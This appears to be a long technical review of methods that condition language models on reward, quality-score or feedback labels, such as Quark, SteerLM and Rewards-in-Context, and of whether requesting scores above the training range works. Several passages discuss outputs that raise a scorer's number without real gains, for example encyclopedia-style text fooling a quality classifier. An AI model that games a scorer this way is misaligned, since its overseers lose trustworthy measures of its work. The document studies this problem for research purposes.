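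Random tokens were hardly better than the original model. The five quantiles are equal parts of the pool, so a model that follows all five tokens accurately and receives them equally often will write text much like the pool it learned from. Adding that text to the pool does little to raise the top quantile. The match isn't perfect, since the chance of a toxic continuation was 0.109 with random tokens and 0.183 with the original model. One likely cause is that Quark sorts texts from all prompts together. With random tokens, the model therefore receives r₅ as often for a nasty prompt as for a harmless one, although continuations of nasty prompts were seldom in r₅ in the pool.

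Training on the best quantile alone gave by far the lowest toxicity, 0.115, but perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92. Distinct two-token sequences, a measure of diversity, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of top texts. Judging a high request by the achieved score alone can be misleading, because the best-scoring variant in the table was also the least fluent and the most repetitive.

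The last row is puzzling. If the model trains only on the best quantile, every example has the same token, so the token carries no information about quality. Yet removing it raised toxicity from 0.115 to 0.263. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that control tokens help, but they don't explain how a constant token could make so much difference.

The KL penalty had a modest effect. Removing it lowered toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192 and raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29. Larger values of β made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic. Sampling more often over the same number of training steps lowered toxicity and made the text more diverse.

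### A narrower top quantile

Developers can ask for better text without leaving the training range by raising K, the number of quantiles. The top token covers the best 50% of the pool with two quantiles, the best 20% with five, and the best 10% with ten. Lu and colleagues tried values from 2 to 10. More quantiles gave lower toxicity, as expected from the top group's higher average score, but slightly worse language.

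Quark could have used more quantiles. With one continuation per prompt, the first pool would have 85,000 texts, so even 100 quantiles would leave 850 texts for the top token. Too many quantiles, like a very strict threshold for "good", would leave too few examples with the top label.

Even in a large pool, individual prompts can have the same shortage. Because Quark sorts the texts for all prompts together, an easy prompt may supply many r₅ texts and a hard one none. A user who combines that hard prompt with the top token is then asking for a pairing the model hasn't seen in training, even though the token itself is common. Abadal Lloret and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied Quark to summaries of Reddit posts. They had the model write 96 summaries of each post, ranked them within that post and trained on two from each quantile. They call this change "crucial for training".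 It gives every prompt its own examples of the best token, but the token now means only that a summary is among the best for its post, and it may still be poor.

### Later methods

Several groups have built on Quark or its quantized scores, but none of the methods described here involved requesting a level above the top one.

*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model to explain its answers to questions. Its method, MARIO, gives each explanation a token for each of several qualities, including plausibility, variety of wording and consistency with the right answer. The user then asks for the highest token on every quality. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 57.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 65.1% with the best version of MARIO. On all five datasets, human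 raters usually preferred MARIO's explanations.

A request for several scores can fall outside the training data even when each score appears there. If three independent qualities each have five equally common levels, only one text in 125 will have the top level on all three. When the qualities conflict, there may be no such text, and the request then combines familiar tokens in a way that never occurred in training. A test of extrapolation would have to count these combinations separately from levels above the training range.

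Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the quantile tokens with words. Their method, ALT, marks toxicity quantiles from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and marks summaries from "Horrible" to "Excellent". Mean maximum toxicity was 0.082, compared with 0.148 for the Quark model on the same version of the scorer. The words probably help because the model already knows roughly what they mean, whereas new tokens start out blank. On summaries, the reward model gave ALT 3.58, Quark 3.52 and PPO 3.38. But when GPT-4 compared pairs of summaries, it preferred Quark's to PPO's only 36% of the time, so the higher achieved score didn't translate into text that a different judge liked better. (PPO's summaries were also longer, and GPT-4 tends to favour length.)

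Li and colleagues' method, TOLE, also uses quantiles but doesn't ask the model for a particular one. It scores each token by how much it changes a classifier's estimate, then adds random noise to the scores without moving them out of their quantile. The noise is meant to stop the model from fitting the classifier's quirks. TOLE reached a toxicity of 0.206, against 0.237 in their run of Quark, and the number of quantiles made little difference to its final results. That doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues, because TOLE's quantiles control the noise, not the level a user asks for.

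### Testing a token above the top one

The five fifths make up the whole pool, so a sixth token, r₆, could not stand for another fifth. A researcher could define r₆ as "better than every text in the pool", which is a meaningful target as long as the model could conceivably write such text. But training would never have shaped the vector for r₆, and the same problem affects any separate token for a score absent from the data.

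To ask for a score above r₅, a researcher could add the difference between the vectors for r₄ and r₅ to the vector for r₅, although nothing in Quark's loss makes the five vectors lie on a line. ALT allows a more natural test, in which a user types "Flawless" where the best training label was "Excellent" and checks whether the model treats the word as a higher grade.

Whatever form r₆ takes, the training loop has to stop before the test, because good new samples would otherwise enter the pool and raise the range. The researcher could then compare average scores under r₅ and r₆ and count the outputs that score above the pool's maximum. An unrelated blank token would serve as a control, since any unfamiliar token might change the text. A second scorer or human raters would help distinguish better writing from text that exploits the first scorer.

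The model also has to follow the tokens it was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) measures this with advantage alignment, the match between the advantage requested and the advantage achieved. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual action in the same situation. Agents trained with the plain method often did not respond to the requested advantage on long, hard tasks. Replacing the true labels with random ones barely changed the direction of their training updates, which suggests that the loss did little to train them to use the labels. If such a model's output did not change in response to r₆, that would not be evidence about extrapolation. Quark does follow its trained tokens on toxicity, since its results are steadily ordered across the five tokens.

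Another approach needs no new token. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, runs a model with and without a condition and exaggerates the difference. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applies it to language models, with a weight γ that gives normal behaviour at 1 and a stronger effect above 1. A version for Quark could contrast the best and worst tokens:

guided p(w) ∝ p(w | r₁) · [ p(w | r₅) / p(w | r₁) ]^γ

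Suppose three possible next words have probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 under r₅, and 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 under r₁. With γ = 2, they become 0.24, 0.75 and 0.01. The second word's probability nearly doubles because the word is four times as likely in good text (r₅) as in bad text (r₁). Very unlikely words can gain too much from this ratio, so *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* adds a threshold that excludes words with low probability under the ordinary prompt.

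Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025), in *MIRO*, did this with images. They trained a 0.36-billion-parameter image generator on seven scores, each divided into bins, then requested the top bin for all seven while steering away from the bottom bins. They proved that the guided model samples from

p(image | top) · [ p(top | image) / p(bottom | image) ]^ω

rescaled to sum to one, where ω is the extra strength of the guidance and the caption stays fixed throughout. The formula favours images that are more clearly "top" than "bottom", which is not quite the same as favouring higher scores. If the scorer puts every finished image in a definite bin, the ratio is equally extreme for all images in the top bin and can't rank them. Any gain inside that bin has to come from the network's uncertain estimates, especially while the image is still half noise.

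On GenEval, which tests whether an image matches its description, MIRO scored 68 and a comparable model without score labels scored 57. This is a good result for requesting the highest scores, but we can't tell from it whether any image outscored the best training images, or how much of the gain came from the guidance. When Dufour and colleagues lowered the target for the aesthetic score from 1 to 0.625 of its scale and left the other six targets at the maximum, the aesthetic score fell from 6.28 to 5.24 and the GenEval score rose from 68 to 75.

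## Fine-grained quality scores and invented labels in pretraining

Asking Quark for a sixth quantile would require a new, untrained token. When developers write the score as ordinary text, users can type any number, such as a 6 for a model trained on documents marked "Quality Score: 3" to "Quality Score: 5". Several groups have pretrained models with metadata, such as a quality score or web address, in front of each document, mainly to make the models learn faster.

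### How a page gets its number

The scores in these experiments come from FineWeb-Edu. The grading prompt in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) gives each page up to 5 points, added one at a time. The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, and the fifth is for outstanding value for teaching in school. A classifier trained on these grades estimates each page's score as a decimal, and FineWeb-Edu includes only pages whose estimate rounds to 3 or more.

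A page with an estimate of 3.74 can therefore have two labels. The coarse label is 4, the estimate rounded to the nearest whole number. The fine label is 37, the estimate multiplied by ten and rounded down. Coarse labels take three values, and fine labels run from 25 to 50.

The classifier isn't strictly bound by the prompt's maximum. In the data shown on Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* page, estimates run from 2.52 to 5.06. This makes the top of the range slightly blurred:

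| Fine label typed by the user | Estimate it stands for | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.00 to 5.09 | Inside the training range, but probably sparse |
| 51 | 5.10 to 5.19 | Just above the range, though the classifier might conceivably give it |
| 60 | 6.00 to 6.09 | A full point above anything the grading prompt allows |
| 100 | 10.00 to 10.09 | Far above the range, but a perfect mark in much ordinary text |

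If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a first digit of 5 was always followed by a 0 in training. The model may have learned to ignore the digit after a 5, in which case 51 to 59 would all work like 50. A request for 60 starts with a 6, which was never the first digit of a training label.

A page's style can also raise its score. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the classifier's scores in all 26 subject areas tested. Human raters scored pages 0.77 points lower on average than the grading language model did, but these were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for other pages. A model that successfully extrapolated to a score of 60 might just write more like an encyclopedia.

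### Coarse and fine scores

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* compares several kinds of metadata in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The researchers put the metadata between two special markers and left the space empty for a tenth of the data. They excluded the metadata from the training loss, so the model learned to use a score without learning to predict one.

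Coarse scores didn't speed up learning. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with them averaged 46.6 on nine benchmarks, against 46.7 for a model pretrained the ordinary way. Without worked examples, it did worse than the ordinary model, 45.8 against 46.7. Training with full web addresses instead raised the five-example average to 47.8, and that model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final result. Adding the coarse score to the address lowered the average to 46.1, below the ordinary model's.

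*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) then tested the fine scores in the same setup. The average rose to 47.3 over three runs, and this model also matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens. Topic labels followed the same pattern. A fixed list of 576 combinations of topic and format gave no improvement, while free-form descriptions written by a language model raised the average to 47.3.

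For these comparisons, the researchers left the space between the markers empty at test time. The results therefore measure how much the model learned from its documents and don't show whether it could follow a request for a 50.

They also don't show that the model learned the order of the scores. Gao and colleagues replaced every web address in their training data with a random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0, and the model learned just as well as it did with readable addresses. Apparently it was enough for the addresses to mark which documents belonged together. Fine scores may help for the same reason, by sorting documents into 26 groups instead of three, in which case the order of the groups would not matter. Some of the gain may not depend on groups at all, since the average still reached 47.1 when Fan and colleagues put the same five blank tokens in front of every document.

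In another experiment, they put the fine score after the document and trained the model to predict it. The predictions were very accurate, so a model of this size can learn fine distinctions on the scale. But estimating a page's score is easier than writing a page to match a requested score, and a model trained this way has no place in its prompt for that request.

### Asking for a 5

In one test of whether the coarse-score model follows a requested score, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* put "Quality Score: 5", the highest label in training, in front of the benchmark questions. The average rose from 46.6 to 47.0. Almost all of the increase came from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 41.0 to 44.3. The ordinary model scored 45.1 on the same questions, so the label mostly recovered the accuracy the coarse-score model had lost there.

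They also had GPT-4o rate short continuations from 1 to 10, using 50 prompts on health and 50 on history. Adding the label alone left the health rating at 8.20 and raised the history rating from 5.36 to 5.67. Adding classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the label's effect, raised the ratings to 8.69 and 6.45. But with the same label and guidance, the ordinary model, which had never trained on a score label, improved from 5.52 to 7.04 on history and got slightly worse on health. So the improvement on history, at least, can't be credited to training on scores.

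Strengthening a label too far can exaggerate its style at the expense of accuracy. When the researchers guided a model towards fashion blogs and asked why Julius Caesar was assassinated, moderate guidance produced a digression about Roman clothing. With stronger guidance, the model answered that he was killed over his taste in makeup, and at the highest setting, that he was killed for wearing too much jewelry. A very strong push towards "educational" could similarly produce the mannerisms of a textbook.

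### Real and invented web addresses

The closest evidence that labels absent from training can work comes from web addresses. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, putting each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They dropped the addresses for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. They made up a suitable address for each of ten benchmarks, without trying alternatives, and gave the same addresses to an ordinary model as a control.

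The table shows accuracy without and with the address for seven of the benchmarks, followed by the average for all ten.

| Benchmark | Invented address | Model trained with addresses | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | testprepportal.com | 36.3 → 36.3 | 36.1 → 36.1 |
| ARC-Easy | sciencestudyquiz.com | 75.7 → 74.2 | 75.1 → 73.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | sciencestudyquiz.com | 44.1 → 44.6 | 42.7 → 42.4 |
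| CommonsenseQA | quizsmart.com | 63.8 → 65.2 | 64.8 → 66.1 |
| HellaSwag | wikihowquiz.com | 67.3 → 67.6 | 66.7 → 66.6 |
| OpenBookQA | factquizmaster.com | 51.2 → 51.6 | 46.0 → 46.2 |
| TruthfulQA | factcheckfun.com | 38.5 → 40.1 | 35.2 → 37.1 |
| Average of ten | | 56.7 → 57.2 | 55.7 → 55.8 |

The average gain of 0.5 points is small but probably real. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of ordinary training on three different sets of data, the average varied by only about 0.1. Single benchmarks varied by up to 0.9, so most of the individual changes mean little. The two largest gains in the table, on CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA, are about as large in the ordinary model, so most of the advantage from training with addresses must come from the three other benchmarks, which had addresses such as socialskillsassessment.com.

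Real addresses had larger effects. In a test without worked examples, factmonster.com, a trivia site, raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 54.7 to 60.9 and on OpenBookQA from 48.4 to 52.4. The address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered them to 53.6 and 47.8. The paper's introduction attributes a six-point gain on commonsense questions to the invented factquizmaster.com, but in the detailed results the gain came from the real factmonster.com. This comparison also doesn't include an ordinary model, so some of the effect could come from what any model learns about web addresses from ordinary text. In a separate test, starting with en.wikipedia.org made both models' text less toxic, with a larger effect on the model trained with addresses.

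### Why an invented address is easier than a higher number

Real addresses in the training data contain words like "fact" and "quiz", and the documents at those addresses tend to contain facts and quizzes. An invented address combines words whose meanings the model has already learned.

The experiment with random strings helps to separate the ability to use invented labels from faster learning. A model can learn quickly from a label like 7dsjuj3a-olp0, so the speed-up doesn't depend on readable parts. But a newly invented random string would presumably give the model no information, so readable parts are probably what makes a new label usable.

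A number has some of this advantage, since a model learns from ordinary text that 51 comes after 50. But ordinary text doesn't show that this scale runs from 25 to 50. Elsewhere, 60 is often a mediocre mark out of 100, so the model could treat a 60 as "better than a 50" or as something like a low pass.

A larger difference is that a score of 60 stands for higher quality than any training page had, while factquizmaster.com is a new name for a familiar kind of text, since the training data contained plenty of quiz pages. The success of invented addresses is therefore evidence that models can combine known properties, but only weak evidence that they can go past the end of a scale. A fairer comparison would be an address that implies higher quality than any real site has, such as flawlessencyclopedia.com. We would still need to check whether the model wrote better text under that address than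 under en.wikipedia.org.

At least one released model has since been pretrained with readable metadata. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting each text's content type, language, domain and source before the text during pretraining. The fields it lists don't include a quality score.

### Five labels, tried one at a time

Cui and colleagues ran the most informative test of different requests, prompting their models with each of the five quality labels in turn. They started with a 7.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 95 billion tokens and continued its training separately on mathematics, on code and on a broad mixture. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, HumanEval and MBPP test programming, and the last column averages eight benchmarks.

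| Label in the prompt | GSM8K (maths model) | MATH (maths model) | HumanEval (code model) | MBPP (code model) | Average (mixture model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 | 53.1 |
| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 | 51.7 |

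With no label in the prompt, the mixture model only matched an ordinary one, which fits the finding that coarse scores don't speed up learning. Using the labels helped much more here than using "Quality Score: 5" did, perhaps because FineWeb-Edu's weakest pages had already been filtered out, so the pages its labels had to separate differed less in quality.

The highest label didn't give the best result in any of the five columns. On code it was worse than every other label, and on HumanEval it was also worse than using no label. Extrapolation can't be the cause, since the model had seen every label in training. Only about 3.5% of the code documents had the top label, and Cui and colleagues say that these tended to be templated and narrow in style. Because the corpus was large, 3.5% was still a lot of code, so the lack of variety was probably a bigger problem than the number of examples.

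The grading instructions are another likely cause. The judge rated writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and efficiency, but never ran the code. On MBPP, programs written under "high" averaged 1,474 characters, compared with 915 under "medium-low". They also often relied on libraries that the test environment didn't have, and 11.7% of them failed because of an import error, compared with 4.1% under "medium-low".

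One failure shows clearly how a model can follow a label and still lose marks. In the original version of MBPP, the mixture model prompted with "high" gave its function a different name from the one the tests called in 58.3% of its attempts, against 3.9% without a label. It preferred descriptive names like calculate_triangular_prism_volume to the expected find_Volume. Its score was 21.8, against 49.6 without a label. When Cui and colleagues put the function's first line in the prompt, which fixed the name, "high" scored 59.4 and no label scored 52.1. The "low" label, however, scored 61.5. (The results in the table above use this corrected version.)

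The judge never graded these outputs, but the longer programs and descriptive names suggest that it might have scored them highly. If so, achieved scores kept rising within the training range while the code became less reliable. If a test found worse code at an unseen sixth level, researchers would have to rule out this same mismatch between score and reliability before attributing the decline to extrapolation.

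Cui and colleagues also trained a version with written critiques in place of the five labels, which raised the mixture model's average from 53.1 to 55.7. They prompted it with whichever of 50 critiques gave the best results. Some of the 50 are extravagant, and one praises a document as having "no room for improvement in clarity, depth or utility". But they imitate critiques from the training data, the strongest of which describe documents that had earned a 5, so prompting with even this praise doesn't request anything above the training range.

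## Asking a fine-tuned chat model for the top score

Developers can also add scores when they fine-tune a chat model. Each training example is then an answer to a prompt, so a user who requests the top score is asking for the best kind of answer to their question. In SteerLM, the first method described here, the top score is the highest rating that raters could give, and many training answers received it.

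### SteerLM and its successor

NVIDIA researchers introduced SteerLM in 2023 as an alternative to reinforcement learning. They trained a model on human ratings to predict an answer's attributes, such as helpfulness, humour and overall quality. This model labelled a large set of existing answers, and a chat model then learned to write each answer from its prompt and labels. *HelpSteer* (2023) applies the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with every attribute on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers requested a 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

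The last two attributes, complexity and verbosity, describe style, and requesting the maximum for them soon stopped being the best choice. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected new rated answers that were about three times as long as the old ones. With these data, requesting a 2 for both attributes gave better answers than requesting a 4. They still requested a 4 for the other three attributes. For coherence, a 4 was only slightly above the new data's average of 3.64.

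Wang and colleagues also identified a more basic weakness in SteerLM. Its training only teaches the model to predict existing answers from their labels, and never checks whether an answer written for a requested score of 4 would earn a 4. SteerLM 2.0 adds that check by using Bayes' rule to set a target distribution, which weights each answer's base probability by the chance that it earns the requested score.

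The base probability comes from an ordinary fine-tuned model. To get the chance that an answer has a given score, Wang and colleagues converted the reward model's single number into probabilities over the five possible scores. An answer with a predicted score of 3.9 is therefore more likely to count as a 4 than one with 3.5. This makes the target slightly more ambitious than strict conditioning, which treats all answers with the same score alike.

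The original SteerLM model then writes ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and each answer gets a weight:

w = p(answer | prompt) · p(score | prompt, answer) / q(answer | prompt, score)

Here q is the probability that the original SteerLM model assigned to the answer. Suppose it wrote two answers to a request for a 4, each with q = 0.03. Answer A has a base probability of 0.02 and a 90% chance of counting as a 4, so its weight is 0.6. Answer B has a base probability of 0.04 and a 30% chance, so its weight is 0.4. The model assigns them equal probability, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. Wang and colleagues ran this procedure twice, sampling new answers from the improved model the second time.

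For a requested score above the scale, such as 5, all the weights would be zero, so training would give no direction for updating the model.

The benefits were narrow. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives answers in short conversations a grade out of 10, ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.96, SteerLM scored 8.17, and the second round of SteerLM 2.0 scored 8.28. But Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. On two other tests, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, SteerLM 2.0 did no better than SteerLM. These benchmarks also don't measure how often SteerLM 2.0 produced a 4 when asked for one.

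### Turning one preference pair into two

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, combined score requests with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of answers. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · log[p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − β · log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] )

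where p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before training, β sets how strongly the loss ties the two together, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

DPO uses only the ranking of two answers, even when a judge has scored both. If the scores are 9 and 8, it makes the second answer less likely even though it is nearly as good as the first, and if they are 1 and 0, it makes a terrible answer more likely. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the first problem on held-out data, where DPO substantially lowered the probability of rejected answers that had scored 5 or more.

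Their remedy is to put a requested score, g, in the prompt and to prefer whichever answer comes closer to it. They define closeness as −(g − r)², where r is the judge's score. For answer A with a 9 and answer B with an 8, this gives:

| Requested score g | Closeness of A | Closeness of B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | B |
| 10 | −1 | −4 | A |

The method turns every original pair into two training pairs with opposite rankings, as in the first two rows. The model learns to write B when the prompt asks for an 8, instead of learning to avoid B.

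The third row shows an unusual property of preference pairs, though it is not part of the method. Ordinary conditional training can use a request for a 10 only if the data contains an answer that scored 10. With pairs, the formula ranks A above B under a request for 10, or even 11, although neither answer earned that score. Developers could therefore train on a request above every score in their data. But the ranking would always be the original one, so this would amount to ordinary DPO with a high number in the prompt.

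Zhang and colleagues wrote the request as a system prompt, a general instruction that precedes the user's question. It describes an assistant that answers "while implicitly achieving the following target score", gives the scale as 1 to 10, and ends with "Overall score:" and a number. During training, they filled in the score of one of the two answers, and when using the trained model they always filled in 10.

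### How much the request contributes

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a public set of answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a strong language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's liking for long answers. These are the results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model:

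| Training | Requested score | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 20.93 | 18.22 |
| Ordinary DPO | None | 21.46 | 19.35 |
| Ordinary DPO | 10 | 24.44 | 20.75 |
| DPO on relabelled pairs | 6 | 25.56 | 18.88 |
| DPO on relabelled pairs | 8 | 28.66 | 25.57 |
| DPO on relabelled pairs | 10 | 31.17 | 27.58 |

Both win rates rise as the requested score goes from 6 to 8 to 10, so the model clearly follows the request. Some of the improvement comes from the wording of the request alone. Asking the ordinary DPO model for a 10 raised its length-controlled win rate by 3 points, although it had never trained on score labels. Training on the labels added another 6.7 points.

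The relabelled data raised the length-controlled win rate of five chat models by 2.5 to 9.7 points over ordinary DPO. Average accuracy on six academic tests rose by less than a point for four of the models and fell slightly for the fifth. Relabelling only half of the original pairs, which kept the dataset at its original size, still gave Qwen2 a win rate of 29.56, so the gain did not come mainly from doubling the number of pairs.

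In a comparison that started from a weaker model, the method had a raw win rate of 13.37%, against 8.21% for SteerLM. Abadal Lloret and colleagues also had trouble reproducing SteerLM. Their modified version drifted far from its starting model and ended with a very high perplexity.

### Is a 10 above the training range?

Zhang and colleagues say that their models can "extrapolate to more optimal regions". They explain this with the pair above, in which the better answer scored 9, and suggest that the model could reach 10 using the features it learned at scores 8 and 9. That would be real extrapolation, because the example contains no answer that scored 10.

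The experiments are different because 10 is the top of GPT-4's scale, and Zhang and colleagues describe the highest-scoring answers in their data as sparse, not absent. They don't report how many there are, so we can't tell whether the model had a handful of 10s or thousands. Many prompts will have no answer that scored 10, as with the hard prompts in Quark, but every fine-tuned model has to apply what it learned from other prompts.

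The win rates can't settle the matter either, because they come from comparisons with another model's answers and don't show what the answers scored on the 1-to-10 scale used in the request. The table also skips 9 and stops at 10. If 9 gave the same result as 10, the model would have plateaued before the top of its training range. A request for 11 would at least test whether the improvement continues, although GPT-4 could never award that score.

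None of the extra experiments in the paper's appendix withholds the examples scored ten. The closest one removes the relabelled pairs whose requested score came from a high-scoring rejected answer. This lowered Qwen2's length-controlled win rate from 31.17 to 29.36, while removing the pairs based on low-scoring rejected answers raised it to 31.81. High-scoring examples are evidently useful, but the highest-scoring preferred answers remained in the data throughout.

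Another experiment rescaled the scores linearly. The win rate was 29.85 with scores from 1 to 5 and 31.81 with scores from 1 to 100. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so a request for 100 is no higher than a request for 10 on the original scale. The experiment shows only that the model can work with different numbers.

Zhang and colleagues had a better opportunity for a test when they replaced GPT-4 with reward models and rescaled the models' scores to lie between 1 and 10. If the best answer in the data scores 10, a better answer could in principle score 11, so a request for 11 would be meaningful, unlike on GPT-4's scale.

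### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about their method. It concerns the gap between the trained model and the best possible one when a user requests the top score. With high probability,

gap ≤ (1/√N) · [ (√6/4) · (1 + eᴮ)² · (C² + 1) · ι + KL ]

N is the number of relabelled pairs, and B is the width of the range of possible rewards. C is the coverage coefficient, ι grows with the variety of reward models that the theory allows, and KL measures how far the best possible model is from the starting one. The bound has a factor of 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it if everything else stays the same.

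An unseen score causes trouble through C. For any reward model that the theory allows, we can compare its error when ranking answers under the top request with its typical error on the training pairs. C is the largest possible ratio of the first error to the second. The factor C² + 1 is 5 when C is 2 and 101 when C is 10, so getting the same bound on that term takes about 400 times as many pairs when C is 10 as when C is 2.

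If the training data contain no requests for a 10, a flexible reward model could be perfect on every training pair and still be wrong about 10. Calculating C would then mean dividing by zero, which would make C infinite. The theorem assumes that C is finite, so it gives no guarantee in this case. Zhang and colleagues also give an upper limit for C that has the density of the training data at the top score in its denominator. If only 1% of the pairs have that score, this limit is at least 100. C may be much smaller, but the limit shows why having few tens weakens the guarantee.

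C can remain finite without any tens if we allow only reward models with a suitable form. If closeness is always −(g − r)², the difference in closeness between two answers is linear in g. In the example with scores 9 and 8, the difference is −1 at a request for 8 and +1 at a request for 9, so it must be +3 at a request for 10. This extrapolation is exact only because the formula was fixed in advance, and a neural network given "Overall score: 10" has no such constraint.

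The method in the theorem also differs slightly from the one in the experiments, because it adds a loss term that trains the model to give reasonable answers when asked for the top score. In the simplest version of this term, the model learns to imitate the preferred answers in the original data, whatever their scores, so it does train with the top score in its prompt.

The best possible model in the theorem can only write text that already has some probability under the starting model. This excludes very little, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, but the KL term grows as the best answers become less likely under the starting model.

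The constants make the bound useless as a numerical estimate. On a scale from 1 to 10, −(g − r)² can vary by 81, so B is at least 81 unless developers rescale the rewards. The factor (1 + eᴮ)² is then about 10⁷⁰, far more than any dataset could offset. The theorem is useful for what it shows about coverage, which agrees with the simpler argument from the training loss.

### Requests four standard deviations above average

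Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) came closer to requesting scores above the training range in *Rewards-in-Context*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on answers labelled with two or three rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They shifted and scaled each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then wrote it in the prompt as a number with one decimal place.

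They chose the highest request by drawing 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and taking the largest, usually about 4. They did not use the best score in the data because a single outlier could have distorted it. If the training rewards also follow a normal distribution, about one answer in 32,000 scores above 4, so a large dataset would contain a few such answers and 4 would be a sparse score.

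The same requested score can be inside the training range for one reward and far outside it for another. Suppose a reward is 1 for 80% of answers and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so even a perfect answer is only half a standard deviation above average. A normalized score of 4 would correspond to an original reward of 2.4, which no answer could earn.

Yang and colleagues report that the average achieved reward was positively correlated with the requested reward, and conclude that the model "has the potential to extrapolate to larger desired rewards". The correlation is good evidence that the model follows its requests. But a correlation across the whole range can be positive even if the achieved reward levels off or falls at the highest requests, and the achieved reward can keep rising without exceeding that of the best training answer.

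They also suggest that SteerLM's small set of whole-number scores may limit its ability to extrapolate. This is plausible, since a model that has seen many values has more chances to learn that the number measures a quantity. They did not compare the two encodings on requests above the range.

The more informative evidence comes from requests for two high rewards together. Users state how much they care about each reward, and a formula turns these weights into requested scores. For a user who cares equally about both, three formulas give very different requests:

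| Formula | Requested score for each reward |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0 |
| Intermediate (p = 2 in the paper) | About 1.7 |
| Maximum (p = ∞ in the paper) | 4 |

The training data almost certainly contains no answer that scores 4 on both rewards. Even if the rewards were independent and normally distributed, only one answer in a billion would score that high on both, and helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, which makes such answers rarer still.

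The request didn't make the model collapse. The maximum formula gave a better overall trade-off between the rewards than the linear one, though for this user the linear formula only produces requests for average answers. The comparison with the intermediate formula is more informative, because the two performed very similarly. If the same holds for the equal-weight user, raising both requests from 1.7 to 4 made almost no difference, as we would expect on a plateau. But Yang and colleagues compared whole curves covering many weights, so they could have missed a difference at this one point.

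For some tasks they also added an online stage, which improved the trade-off. The model answered prompts that requested scores near the top of the range. They scored the answers, kept those that did well on at least one reward, and, as in Quark, trained the model on them, using the scores the answers had actually achieved.

The method worked badly when the two rewards were positively correlated. The model's output seemed to depend on only one of the two numbers. A researcher who raised only the other number above its training range would see no change and could mistake this for a plateau.

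### Requests in the form of feedback

A request can also use words instead of a numerical score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model they call a feedback-conditional policy on answers preceded by a critic's comments. A user writes the praise they want the answer to receive, such as "correct and clear", before the question, and the model writes an answer to match.

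Luo and colleagues compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. In the same way, a model that has seen one answer with the comment "correct but too long" and another with "concise but wrong" might learn to write one that is correct and concise. If the starting model seldom writes an ideal answer, pure praise may be rare in the data, so the ability to combine comments would be valuable.

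Bayes' rule applies again, with the probability of a comment in place of the probability of a score. Luo and colleagues state that the optimum of their training objective matches the correct distribution only for comments that can occur in the data. For other comments, the result depends on what the model has already learned about language.

They began with Qwen2.5-7B and had it write eight answers to each mathematics problem. They dropped the problems where all eight were right or all were wrong, then picked one right and one wrong answer for each of the others. GPT-5-nano wrote the comments. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the comment in the prompt had a large effect:

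| Comment in the prompt | Accuracy of the feedback-trained model (%) | Accuracy of the ordinary chat version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely positive | 68.5 | 76.2 |
| Correct but wordy | 61.1 | 77.5 |
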